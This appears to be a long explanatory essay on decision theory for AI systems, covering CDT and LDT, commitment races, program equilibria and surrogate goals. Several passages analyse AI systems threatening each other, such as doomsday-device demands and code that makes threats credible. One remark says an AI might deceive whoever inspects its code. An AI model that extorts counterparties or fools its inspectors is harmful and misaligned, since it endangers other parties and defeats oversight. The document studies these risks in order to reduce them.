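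Yudkowsky accepted that a CDT system could be safe if its designers kept it narrow. He thought the first powerful AI should do a limited task that stops a more dangerous AI from destroying the world soon afterwards. A CDT agent could plausibly do this if it considered only things near it in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every domain, and could not freely rewrite itself. He thought CDT was unsuitable for a system meant to carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, but he did not want anyone to build such a system first.

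He saw a reason for research even with the narrow system, since designers would need to understand LDT to know how to restrict a CDT agent's thinking. He compared them to programmers choosing a sorting algorithm. He would trust someone who understood quicksort and chose mergesort because it was easier to debug, but would have less trust in someone who chose mergesort because it was the best algorithm she thought she could understand.

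### What commitment can fix

Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies conflict between AI systems, thinks that supporters of LDT exaggerate its advantages. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argues that a CDT agent can commit itself wherever its commitment physically affects how others treat it. Two CDT programs that can read each other's code can even cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if each follows the instruction "cooperate if the other program's code is identical to mine, and otherwise defect". If either program changed its instruction, the other would read the change and defect, so CDT favours keeping the instruction.

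A commenter replied that a CDT agent that keeps making such commitments has in effect become an LDT agent. DiGiovanni disagreed, because the two still act differently when a commitment cannot influence anyone. That leaves two kinds of case:

- The agent had no earlier chance to commit, as when Omega appears without warning and asks for $100.
- The agent's counterpart makes its own commitment without having observed the agent's.

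DiGiovanni does not think CDT agents are at a disadvantage in these cases. He expects competition to favour agents that others treat well after observing them, and sees no reason why it would favour agents that pay for predictions they never had a chance to influence. This is convincing for Omega's surprise request, since an agent that refuses is $100 better off, but less so for the ultimatum game. If an LDT responder fixed his policy before a CDT proposer could commit, she ends up with one cent in the actual world, and he would have demanded less if he had predicted that she would refuse.

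A CDT agent could narrow the gap by making one broad commitment as early as possible, for instance to act from then on in whatever way it would have wanted to commit to. Predictions that others made before the commitment would still be a problem, and for an AI system these could include predictions by anyone who had a copy of its code during training.

### Selling boxes to a CDT agent

The exploiter does not have to follow LDT. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or none. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and both of them know that she is right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys contains money only 25% of the time, so he gets back 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average for his dollar, and she makes $0.25.

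A CDT buyer buys a box anyway. He knows that the seller left at most one box empty, so his probabilities for the two boxes being full add up to at least 1, and at least one box must have a probability of ½ or more. He expects to gain at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty. An EDT or LDT buyer would decline.

The seller needs only a slight edge over chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The CDT buyer still expects at least $1.05 for his dollar, but she pays out only 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.95, on average. People are often predictable enough for this to work. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it had lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller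 has its source code, she can predict it perfectly. Letting the buyer toss a coin may not help, because a seller who can see him toss it could empty both boxes whenever he does.

Commitment helps this buyer only if he can make it before the seller's prediction. In a second version of the scenario, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A CDT buyer who cannot commit himself accepts, because he knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average. He pays even though he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. If he could commit himself on Monday, he would commit to buying a box, because the seller has already filled the boxes or left them empty and buying one looks profitable. Before the prediction, CDT would tell him to commit to buying nothing.

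### How far this applies to real systems

Many weaknesses that look serious in theory rarely cause large losses. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) makes this point about money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent with a certain loss. Someone with an apple who prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas, and apples to carrots could pay a penny for each exchange and end up with the apple again, three pennies poorer. Company boards can have preferences like these, since majority voting sometimes produces a cycle even when every member's preferences are consistent. Boards vote this way despite fierce competition between companies.

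Bales, a philosopher, gives two reasons why immunity to money pumps matters less than it seems. A weakness does no harm unless someone knows about it, wants to use it and is able to. An exploiter also usually has other methods, such as lying, economic pressure, force or better information. Developers might protect an AI system better by teaching it about financial markets than by putting the same effort into making its preferences perfectly consistent.

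Bales set aside the dispute between CDT and EDT, and a CDT agent can have perfectly consistent preferences, so his conclusions do not transfer directly. But his two reasons also apply to the seller of boxes, who has to find a CDT buyer, predict the buyer's choice better than chance, and prefer this scheme to ordinary fraud. Bales also notes that an adversary with access to an AI's source code might make some forms of exploitation more likely. Such access would make the box scheme easy, so his reassurance is weakest for systems whose code other parties can obtain.

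Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, argues that a weakness of this kind could persist even in a superintelligent system, because it might cause failures only when an adversary sets up the right situation. He does not expect AI systems to follow CDT, or any other single theory, all the time. How a system behaves in a given kind of problem depends on how it learned. For example, a system that plays Newcomb's problem many times and learns only from the money it receives will find that taking one box pays better. If it also learns from what it would have received by choosing differently, it will find that taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more.

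DiGiovanni cites a result by Bell and colleagues (2021) on reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. Under some assumptions, one common type of reinforcement learning can settle only on policies that still look best to the system once it knows it will follow them. In Newcomb's problem, that means taking both boxes. A developer who has never heard of decision theory could therefore produce a system that behaves like a CDT agent.

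Casper expects most of these weaknesses to disappear when a system builds a successor, since an agent that uses any useful decision theory to decide whether to keep that theory will recognise the theory's mistakes. In his example, an agent can rewrite itself before it faces the problem. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, which depends on predictions that others made before the rewriting. Casper's example does not show whether real systems would make such repairs.

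### How much of the danger research removes

Research has already dealt with much of the danger from ordinary predictors. A designer who knows about the box scheme can test a system for the weakness, train it to decline such offers, or keep it from betting against anyone who can predict it. Casper suggests that a system might fix some of its own weaknesses by reading papers like his. Because these results are public, more research of the same kind would add little protection.

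The research also helps exploiters. The responder who demands $9.99 is using LDT, and anyone who learns how CDT agents lose can use that knowledge to take their money. The seller of boxes needs only good predictions, so she would be dangerous even if nobody had studied decision theory. Nobody has worked out how the two sides would divide the $10 if both used LDT.

Making an AI system harder to exploit is not always good. Casper considers whether people could control a dangerous system by luring it into bets that make it lose the resources it needs. He sees two difficulties with this. A powerful system might not follow the rules of the game, and its overseers could often get the same result by simply paying it. Still, people facing an AI with bad aims would have no reason to make it better at bargaining.

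New work could help most by protecting systems against predictions that others make before those systems can commit. A CDT agent would not fix this weakness because it would not see it as one, so designers would have to address it from the start. A system with this weakness could lose almost all of its gains from a trade, but only if a rival predicted it very early, later recognised it or its successor, and was willing to give up real gains by refusing fair offers. The case for this danger rests on worked examples, not on AI systems that have lost something to such a rival. These examples give designers a reason to understand LDT, but they are only a weak reason to think that a system without it is in serious danger.

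## How commitment races begin and go wrong

An agent that commits before others predict its behavior is much harder to exploit, so every agent has a reason to commit as early as possible. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents trying to commit before their rivals may do so before they have thought enough, and that the results could be disastrous for all of them.

His argument concerns agents that he calls consequentialists, in a narrow sense of the word. They choose entirely by the expected consequences of the options in front of them, and they do not care how those options came about. If a rival has rigged the options with a threat, that is history and carries no weight. He thinks CDT, EDT and standard game theory all describe agents of roughly this kind. The argument then runs as follows:

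1. Such an agent will threaten anyone who might give in and is unlikely to retaliate.
2. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless giving in would attract too many further threats.
3. Whichever of two such agents binds itself first can therefore dictate terms to the other. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, a driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver now does better to swerve.
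4. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the other does, even if it still knows little about the world, its rival or the theory of bargaining.
5. If both commit in ignorance of each other, both steering wheels are gone and neither driver can swerve.

In step 4, the advantage of committing first leads to a race. All the agents would be better off if they all took longer to think, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. Kokotajlo accepts that agents also have reasons to wait and learn more, but he claims that the incentive to go first will make them commit much sooner than would otherwise be best.

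### What it means to go first

Which agent goes first depends on how much each has learned about the other when it makes its choice, and has little to do with clock time. Suppose one AI system binds itself in March and another, knowing nothing of the first, binds itself in June. Neither has gone first in the relevant sense, because the June system took no account of the March commitment, and the two commitments may clash. Now suppose that an engineer in 2030 works out what a system built in 2040 will insist on, and plans around it. The system has gone first, even though it did not exist when she gave way.

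Knowledge can therefore be a disadvantage in a commitment race, as it can be for the better predictor in extortion. When a reader objected that better-informed agents should win, Kokotajlo described a party that knows nothing about the other and commits to war unless it gets the terms it wants. If the other party knows enough to foresee this and would rather give in than fight, the ignorant party gets its way.

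An agent in this position has a reason to stop learning. Another reader pointed out that a commitment is useless unless the rival learns of it, so a driver in Chicken can defend himself by wearing a blindfold. If both drivers wear one, neither has any reason to throw out his steering wheel. But a blindfolded driver has also committed himself in a way, because he will act on whatever he already believed and hopes his rival will notice this and adjust.

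Becoming updateless is a much broader commitment. An ordinary commitment covers one kind of situation, such as a demand for money, but an agent that becomes updateless settles how it will respond to all future offers and threats, including those from parties it has not yet thought about. If it believes at the time that certain agents give in to pressure, it will pressure them from then on. If it believes that others have already committed to a demand, it may well meet that demand.

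A narrow consequentialist has a strong incentive to make this change early, since it gets so many commitments at once. But no real agent can work out all the implications of what it knows, so it has to decide how long to study game theory before making the change. In an acausal setting, where distant parties respond to their predictions of its reasoning, it cannot bluff to buy time.

### A game of Chicken

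To see when the race ends badly, suppose each driver can either commit to going straight or yield. The table gives your payoffs.

| | The other driver yields | The other driver commits |
|---|---|---|
| You yield | 0 | −1 |
| You commit | +1 | −10 |

Let *r* be the probability that the other driver commits. Committing is worth (1 − *r*) × 1 − *r* × 10 = 1 − 11*r*, and yielding is worth −*r*, so committing is better when *r* is below 0.1.

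Suppose both drivers are certain to commit. Each must have believed that *r* was below 0.1 when it was actually 1. If each had known that the other would commit, both would have yielded. Disaster is therefore certain only when agents misjudge *r*.

Agents who estimate each other accurately can still crash occasionally. If each driver commits 10% of the time, both options are worth −0.1 to the other, so neither has a reason to change, and they crash in one game out of a hundred. If a crash were worth −1,000 instead of −10, the options would be equally good when the other driver committed one time in a thousand, and drivers who committed at that rate would crash once in a million games. Higher stakes therefore make crashes rarer between agents who judge each other correctly, but they also make a crash caused by misjudgment much worse.

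Haste is dangerous because it leads to poor estimates. A driver might reason that a crash is so costly that almost anyone would yield, conclude that *r* is about 1%, and commit. If the other driver reasons the same way, they crash. Even a careful estimate can lead to this result. A driver who is 90% sure that *r* is 2%, but gives a 10% chance to its being 50%, should use the weighted average, 6.8%. She commits, expecting to gain about 0.25. If *r* is actually 50%, the expected value of her commitment was −4.5. DiGiovanni makes the general point that a conflict can look worth risking beforehand and still leave everyone worse off.

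Logical decision theory helps if the drivers know that they reason alike. Both will settle on the same probability *q* of committing. The gains from winning and the losses from yielding then cancel out, leaving an expected payoff of −10*q*², which is highest when *q* is zero, so both yield. A similar idea appears in a 2009 discussion that a reader of Kokotajlo's post found: an agent following a logical theory can't win just by thinking less, because its opponents may decide to think less for the same reason. This protection depends on the agents being close copies in matching positions, and few bargains meet that condition.

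### Two ideas of fairness

Commitment races can go wrong even without greed. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory, see the danger of bullies, and rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. But they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, and when they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

The two ideas he mentions are rules from bargaining theory, and they can give different answers. For example, suppose two parties can share gains of up to 10 units, the second party can use at most 6 of them, and both get nothing if they fight. If their gains are *u*₁ and *u*₂, then *u*₁ + *u*₂ ≤ 10 and *u*₂ ≤ 6.

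The *Nash solution* is the division that maximizes the product of the two gains. Here that is (5, 5), with a product of 25. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. The first party could gain at most 10 and the second at most 6, so the total of 10 is split in the ratio 10 to 6. That gives (6.25, 3.75), which is 62.5% of each party's maximum.

| | First party gets | Second party gets |
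|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 5 | 5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| Each demands its share under the rule that favours it | 6.25 | 5 |

The demands in the last row add up to 11.25, but there are only 10 units to share. If each party has bound itself to punish anyone who asks for more than its own rule allows, they fight over 1.25 units and lose all 10. Either would have done better by accepting the other's rule.

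Neither rule is obviously wrong, so an honest designer could choose either. Both give (5, 5) if the second party can use all 10 units, and they differ only in whether that party's limited capacity should reduce its share.

The decision to commit is again a gamble on what the other party has done. Suppose that an uncommitted party gives in to a committed one, and that two uncommitted parties split the difference between the rules. The first party then gains by committing to Kalai–Smorodinsky if the chance that the second has committed to Nash is below one in nine. The second gains by committing to Nash if the chance that the first has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky is below one in seven. But a party that sees its commitment as purely defensive may not realize that it is gambling, since both parties would expect any reasonable counterpart to accept a fair rule.

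Reasoning alike does not help the parties as it helps the two drivers, because both may follow the same instruction, such as "insist on what is fair", and still make incompatible demands. DiGiovanni separates the problem of reaching an outcome that cannot be improved for everyone from the problem of choosing among such outcomes. In this example, every division from (4, 6) to (10, 0) uses up all the gains, and the parties can agree to avoid waste without agreeing on which division to choose.

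Something like this may already happen among people. One reader of the commitment races post said he knew of several groups that had ended up permanently retaliating against each other because they were coordinating on slightly different principles. The groups were trying to be rational, and some drew on this kind of theory. His account is weak evidence because he gave no details, but it suggests that knowing the theory is not enough to prevent the mistake.

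### The problem of starting beliefs

Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* disputes the view that commitment races will disappear because superintelligent systems will all be updateless. Soto argues that an updateless agent still faces the problem and has merely settled it in advance, using its initial beliefs.

Rivals in Chicken may be stubborn or responsive. Stubborn rivals always go straight. Responsive rivals work out your policy, then yield if you never yield and go straight if you would give way. If a proportion *s* of rivals are stubborn, never yielding has an expected value of (1 − *s*) × 1 − *s* × 10 = 1 − 11*s*. Yielding to anyone who looks determined has a value of −1, because both kinds of rival then go straight. Never yielding is the better policy if *s* is below 2/11, or about 18%.

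An updateless agent that initially believes *s* is 5% will adopt the policy of never yielding and expect to average 0.45 a game. If *s* is really 30%, it will average −2.3, when it could have had −1. An agent that revised its policy after meeting a few stubborn rivals would avoid later crashes, but responsive rivals could then profit by pretending to be stubborn. Soto regards this as a basic trade-off. An agent that lets its action depend on what it learns about a rival can avoid a crash, but it also gives the rival some control over what it does.

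Yudkowsky objected that updatelessness stops information from harming an agent. Soto accepted that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, but his point was about which information the agent lets its actions depend on. Only its starting beliefs can settle that. If the agent learned everything first and then decided what to use, that decision would itself depend on everything it had learned, and a rival could exploit this too.

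If two updateless agents start with different beliefs, they may adopt incompatible policies, and each has a reason to fix its policy before the other does. Demski described the result as "a race to make the most uninformed decision."

Soto argued that greater intelligence may not help, because although a smarter agent should start with better beliefs, its rivals will be smarter too. Similarly, a Go system finds it easier to beat humans as it improves, but not to beat a copy of itself. Competition might remove rash agents, as it tends to ruin gamblers who stake everything on favourable bets, but it might also remove agents that lose their resources by adapting to every bully. Soto thought it less likely than not that superintelligent systems would all settle on a similar degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily when they met.

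This is a good argument against relying on updatelessness alone, but it does not show that starting beliefs will be bad enough to cause a disaster. Soto allows that agents might notice that some kinds of learning are usually safe, and learn a great deal before fixing any policy. The outcome depends largely on how well an agent understands its likely rivals when it stops revising its policy towards them, and a race gives it a reason to stop early.

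### Whether capable agents would race

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents that "in some sense, act like idiots" when they meet an apparently committed rival. He would accept such a rival's unfair demand just rarely enough that it earns the rival no more than a fair one would, as he suggests doing with low offers in the ultimatum game. His response would not depend on when the rival committed.

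In the bargaining example, a second party following this rule would accept the first party's demand for 6.25 units just under 80% of the time. The first party would average slightly less than 5 units, so its commitment would gain it nothing. The second party would average about 3, less than the 3.75 it would get by always giving in. It takes this loss so that rivals have no reason to make such demands.

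A critic replied to Yudkowsky that a rival can do the same thing back, punishing him in proportion to the gap between his idea of fairness and its own, so that he would do best to adopt its idea. Yudkowsky answered that he would refuse to play such a game, and that anyone who insisted on playing it would get nothing from him. The critic agreed that this would be bad for the insistent party but pointed out that it would also be bad for Yudkowsky. Like refusing threats, his policy does not deter a rival that committed itself without considering how others would respond.

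Dai has worked on the problem off and on since 2009 and is less sure than Yudkowsky that it has a good solution, even in theory. He does not know how to turn what Yudkowsky would do in one game into a general decision theory. He finds it plausible that the answer is for everyone to race as cleverly as possible, perhaps with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he did not know how to resolve. He had described what he thought a solution must be like but had not derived one.

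Kokotajlo agrees with Yudkowsky that agents worth calling rational would probably avoid these disasters. He is less confident that the AI systems people actually build will avoid them. Designers who ask experts what rationality is will hear about CDT, EDT and game theory. A system might also pick up such ideas early in its development, when it is still unwise, or learn them because they work well in tasks with no other agents. By the time it could change itself into a better agent, it might already be thinking about how to commit first.

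Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, so there is no reason to expect them from AI. *The Commitment Races problem* answers that people are bad at binding themselves, whereas a program can do it by altering its own code and can more easily make the commitment credible. Some AI systems will be hard to retaliate against, and some may not expect to meet other powerful agents who would learn that they had given in. People also threaten and fight each other often where no government stops them.

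In later comments Kokotajlo was more hopeful, because he thought real agents, human or AI, were unlikely to start out as narrow consequentialists and would probably have acquired some defences against exploitation. He argued that bullying is a poor strategy in a population with many agents that have such defences, because it leads to constant fights. For example, most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. A critic replied that human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and fairly content, and that a superintelligent one could demand far more.

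Cohen's point about a dominant system applies to races too. The target of a threat has no reason to concede more than it would lose if the threat were carried out, so commitments by much weaker rivals give a system little reason to concede. Kokotajlo accepts that, for this reason, races might not matter much on Earth, though he thinks acausal bargaining would remain a concern.

### A proposed solution

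The LessWrong post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (12 April 2025) argued that superintelligent systems would not need to hurry. An agent has to commit before it simulates its rival and sees the rival's commitment, and before its own reasoning becomes too complex for the rival to simulate, but neither deadline is close. Each agent can therefore think for as long as it likes, in general terms, about what its rival will probably demand, and commit before simulating it.

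The parties may still guess wrong, so the post adds a rule that limits the damage. Suppose each commits to taking 51% of a pie. Under the rule, each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a point for each point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both are first cut to 49%. Each is now two points short, so each destroys one more point of the other's share, which increases both shortfalls. Each party's share *x* settles at *x* = 49 − ½(51 − *x*), which gives *x* = 47. Their demands overlapped by two points, and each ends up with three points less than an even split would have given.

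Without the additional half-point penalty, a party could demand 70% at no risk. It would get 70% from anyone who asked for only 30% and still get 49% from everyone else.

Under this rule, losses grow quickly with the overlap. If each party demands 50 + *d* per cent, each gets 50 − 3*d* per cent. Two parties that demand 55% get 35% each, and two that demand 60% get 20%. In the dispute over whether to use the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the first party gets 3.75 units and the second gets 2.5. Both do much better than if they got nothing, though each would have done better to accept the other's rule.

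Within four days, the writer qualified the claim that superintelligent systems could easily solve the problem. On 13 April the writer noticed that the claim assumes both parties can think carefully about what to demand without accidentally imagining each other accurately enough to be influenced, but still gave the solution a 75% chance of working. On 16 April the writer added a "potentially fatal flaw" involving what the post calls a rock with an ultimatum, an agent so simple and rigid that nobody can negotiate with it.

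The original post dismissed rocks, arguing that they are either stupid or the work of cleverer agents, with whom one would really be bargaining. But a careful agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any rock that became one without knowing about the exception. On the post's assumptions, this only helps the agent. It does better whenever it meets such a rock, and it creates no additional rocks, because the exception excludes anyone who became a rock to exploit it. Every careful agent therefore has a reason to add the exception, which again gives an advantage to agents that rashly turn themselves into rocks without first learning how others would respond.

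A commenter answered that refusing a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one. If agents who wanted an unfair share made most of the rocks, players will learn to suspect all rocks and refuse them. The writer thought this might better explain how races could end fairly, but became less certain that they do. The explanation requires a complex agent's reactions to influence a much simpler agent that cannot simulate it, perhaps because the simpler agent can imagine some of the basic reasoning they share. The writer now claims only that the penalty rule might stop a small overlap from escalating into a disaster. DiGiovanni also expects capable agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but warns against confident arguments for that view. He thinks updatelessness and conditional commitments can keep agents from overlooking obvious contingencies, but that agents still gain by limiting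 how much their decisions depend on each other's.

### Whether research spreads the motive to commit

The best evidence that the research itself could start a race is a remark Kokotajlo made about himself. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless. A few years later, he was glad that he had been unable to commit to anything. He compared himself to a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asked readers to imagine the result if she had been able to bind herself. When someone later asked what would have happened if he had succeeded, he had no clear example, but he thought every version of updatelessness he knew of would have led to some disastrous behaviour.

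Kokotajlo made his resolution quickly, before he understood the drawbacks, as the theory of commitment races predicts. He was safe because people cannot rewrite themselves, whereas an AI system with access to its own code or training might be able to. But this is one person's recollection, and the resolution did no harm. He also recalls a friend announcing during a board game that he was committing to make Kokotajlo lose if Kokotajlo played a certain move, which he calls normal fun in rationalist circles. Neither anecdote shows that anyone has made a damaging commitment because of this research.

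The motive to commit first is also much older than the research. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed the advantage of binding oneself in *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described two people on a desert island, one of whom always carries out his threats and enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. The master then forgets this and demands a coconut under the same threat, the slave refuses, and the master blows up the island. An AI system that had read only ordinary game theory could learn from such cases that committing first is an advantage.

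The newer research adds a way to make all the commitments in one step, along with an argument that a rational agent would take that step. An agent that wanted to be rational might take it without comparing the likely gains with the harm from a crash. Here the research probably does strengthen the motive to commit.

The commitment races problem is also the main reason for caution about committing. Kokotajlo says it made him more sceptical of commitments in general, even ones that seem good. In the game of Chicken, committing is worthwhile only if the chance that the other driver has committed is below 10%. An agent that learns how many others have the same motive should raise its estimate of that chance, and may then decide to yield. The danger is greatest when an agent has learned why it should commit but not yet that others are likely to do the same. Kokotajlo was in that position for years.

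Learning about races could also make an agent hurry, if it believes its rivals are about to commit but have not yet done so. *The Commitment Races problem* considers the objection that an AI system gullible enough to be rushed in this way would also fall for many other urgent arguments, and would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes so but would not count on it. The objection is weak because, with the payoffs in the table, a narrow consequentialist that could commit first would be right to do so if its rival would then yield.

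## Whether tools for making commitments help or harm

The drivers in Chicken crash because each binds herself before she can take account of what the other has done. Some researchers have therefore designed better commitments, such as ones that depend on what the other party does, that limit the damage when bargaining fails, or that bind only after a delay. AI systems could use these tools more easily than people can, because they can write a commitment into code. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that credible commitments can stabilise deals that benefit everyone, but can also make threats more efficient. Whether a tool helps or harms therefore depends largely on what a threatener could do with it and on what happens when only one side adopts it.

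### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma once, and each writes a program to play for them. If both programs cooperate, each person gets 2. If both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Each person gets 1 more if their program defects, whatever the other program does, so ordinary programs defect.

If each program can read the other's source code before it acts, Alice's program can follow the earlier instruction to cooperate only with an identical program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses these payoffs and calls such a program CliqueBot. Bob gets 2 if he submits a copy and at most 0 if he submits anything else, so once both submit CliqueBot, neither has a reason to change.

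In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz gave the name *program equilibrium* to this kind of outcome, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own program. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) cites earlier work on the same device by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, long before anyone wrote about UDT.

Alice can use the same device to make a threat. She publishes a text that cooperates with her new program and defects against any other. Her new program defects 60% of the time and cooperates 40% of the time against this text, and always defects against anything else. If Bob submits the text, he gets 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.2 on average, and she gets 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6. If he submits anything else, he gets at most 0. His best choice is therefore to submit the text, and she cannot gain by changing her program, because his would then defect, so this is also a program equilibrium.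 DiGiovanni made the general point in a reply to Yudkowsky: a player could use a program to demand an outcome barely better for the other player than mutual defection.

Code can also make a costly threat more believable. Alice's button, from the earlier example, costs her $500 to press, so Bob could doubt that she would press it if he refused to pay. If she has a program press it unless he pays, and he can read that program, he no longer has reason to doubt the threat. But if he has meanwhile submitted a program that never pays, her program presses the button and both of them lose.

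*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) summarises results known as folk theorems, which show that players who can commit through conditional programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each of them at least what they could guarantee alone. These outcomes include the fair deal, but also many unfair ones.

CliqueBot is also brittle, since one extra space in Bob's copy would make both programs defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013, describes a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate even if their texts differ, through self-supporting reasoning like that in Payor's lemma. No other program can exploit them, because they never cooperate without proving that it will cooperate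 too.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a simpler version, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends as soon as one program cooperates outright. With ε at 5%, this takes about 20 steps on average, and every program in the chain then cooperates. The drawback is that the program also cooperates 5% of the time with programs that always defect.

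All these designs assume that the code a party shows is the code that governs its behaviour. DiGiovanni notes that an AI system may have the incentive and the ability to fool whoever checks. Proving things about a large neural network is also much harder than proving them about a program of a few lines, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the cooperation result a proof of concept.

Using conditional commitments to cooperate requires both players to commit. If Bob's program cannot read code, Alice's CliqueBot defects, and she is no worse off than before. But Alice can use a commitment to threaten Bob even if he makes none, as long as he can understand her program and is still free to give in. This is a reason to be wary of research that makes conditional commitments easier in general.

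### Reducing the cost of conflict

Two parties who can commit together still have to choose a deal. Two drivers could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, but a driver who expects the other to swerve anyway would refuse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that if both drivers expect to win, no single agreement looks like an improvement to both.

A *safe Pareto improvement* avoids this difficulty. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the parties would have bargained without it. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains that someone who must choose which of two games Alice and Bob will play tomorrow can sometimes know that one is better for both without predicting how they will play either game.

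In the game of Chicken, making a crash less harmful can leave both drivers worse off. The table uses a version of the game from Sauerberg and Oesterheld. Each cell gives your payoff, then the other driver's. The last two rows assume that each driver dares just often enough to make the other indifferent between daring and swerving.

| | Original game | Crash made milder | Safe improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
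| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| You dare, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| You swerve, the other dares | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Chance that each driver dares | 17% | 40% | 17% |
| Average payoff to each | 2.67 | 2.20 | 3.83 |

When only the crash becomes milder, drivers dare more often. They crash in 16% of games instead of about 3%, and their average payoff falls. In the last column, every payoff is half the original payoff plus 2.5. Rescaling payoffs this way never changes which option is better, so the drivers have the same reasons to dare or swerve as in the original game. Every outcome is also at least as good for both drivers as it was originally.

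The extra value comes from the other driver's option to concede, which gives you 8 and her nothing. She would normally never use it, because swerving always gives her more. Under the agreement, each driver writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and both reveal their papers together. If you wrote "dare" and she wrote "swerve", you dare, she concedes, and you pay her 3, which leaves you with 5 and her with 3. If you both wrote "dare", you crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, which gives each of you −2 on average.

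Without the option to concede, the drivers' combined payoff could never exceed 6, which they already get whenever they avoid a crash. Only the crash outcome could then improve, as in the middle column. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the players can often overcome such limits by selling an outside party a contract whose value depends on what is written on the papers. In their tests on randomly generated games, allowing payments between players made safe improvements much more common.

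The argument assumes that the drivers will treat the pieces of paper exactly as they would have treated the cars. That is reasonable for two programs that calculate payoffs, but less certain for anyone who fears a real crash in a way the payoffs don't capture.

### Deflecting a threat

A *surrogate goal* is a goal that a party gives its agent so that threateners will target that goal instead of something the party itself cares about. Suppose Bob has an AI agent that handles Alice's demands for him. He makes the agent dislike Alice burning $490 of her own money in his name as much as it dislikes her pressing the button that destroys $10,000 of his.

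Alice demands $1,000, and Bob's agent gives in to 60% of such demands, whichever threat she makes.

| | Alice threatens to press the button | Alice threatens to burn $490 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's average result | 0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $500 = $400 | 0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $490 = $404 |
| Bob's average result | −0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $10,000 = −$4,600 | −0.6 × $1,000 = −$600 |

Alice gains $4 on average by switching to the harmless threat, so she switches. She still threatens Bob, and he still pays as often as before, but his average loss falls by $4,000 because he has removed the damage that occurs when he refuses.

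Only Bob has to adopt the surrogate goal for this to work, but Alice has to believe that he has. If she thought his agent would give in to the burning threat only half the time, she would expect $255 from it and would use the button instead. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni) proposes making the surrogate threat cheaper for the threatener to compensate for this risk. In this case it would have to cost Alice less than $200. But a $200 threat is profitable against anyone who gives in one time in six, compared with one in three for the button, so a target who makes the surrogate threat too attractive may receive more threats.

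Another design, called *renegotiation*, keeps each party's original strategy and adds a clause for when bargaining fails. In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Without renegotiation, the device goes off. Adding the clause doesn't change either system's demand, but if talks fail and both have the clause, each proposes that they compete for control without the device, and they do so if the proposals match.

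If only one system has the clause, that system behaves as it would have without it. The device still goes off, but the clause does no additional harm. The systems also don't have to agree on what is fair.

### Objections to surrogate goals

The most serious worry is that a party who expects conflict to do little damage will demand more. Suppose an AI system would demand 50% of some resource if failing to agree meant a real war, but demands 60% because it expects its rival to accept the result of a simulated war. If the rival demands 45% and has not adopted the scheme, the demands total 105%, and the two fight a real war that they would otherwise have avoided.

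DiGiovanni describes two possible safeguards:

- *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not the other side takes part.
- *Foreknowledge independence* requires the demand that the agent would have made if it had known from the start that the other side would not take part.

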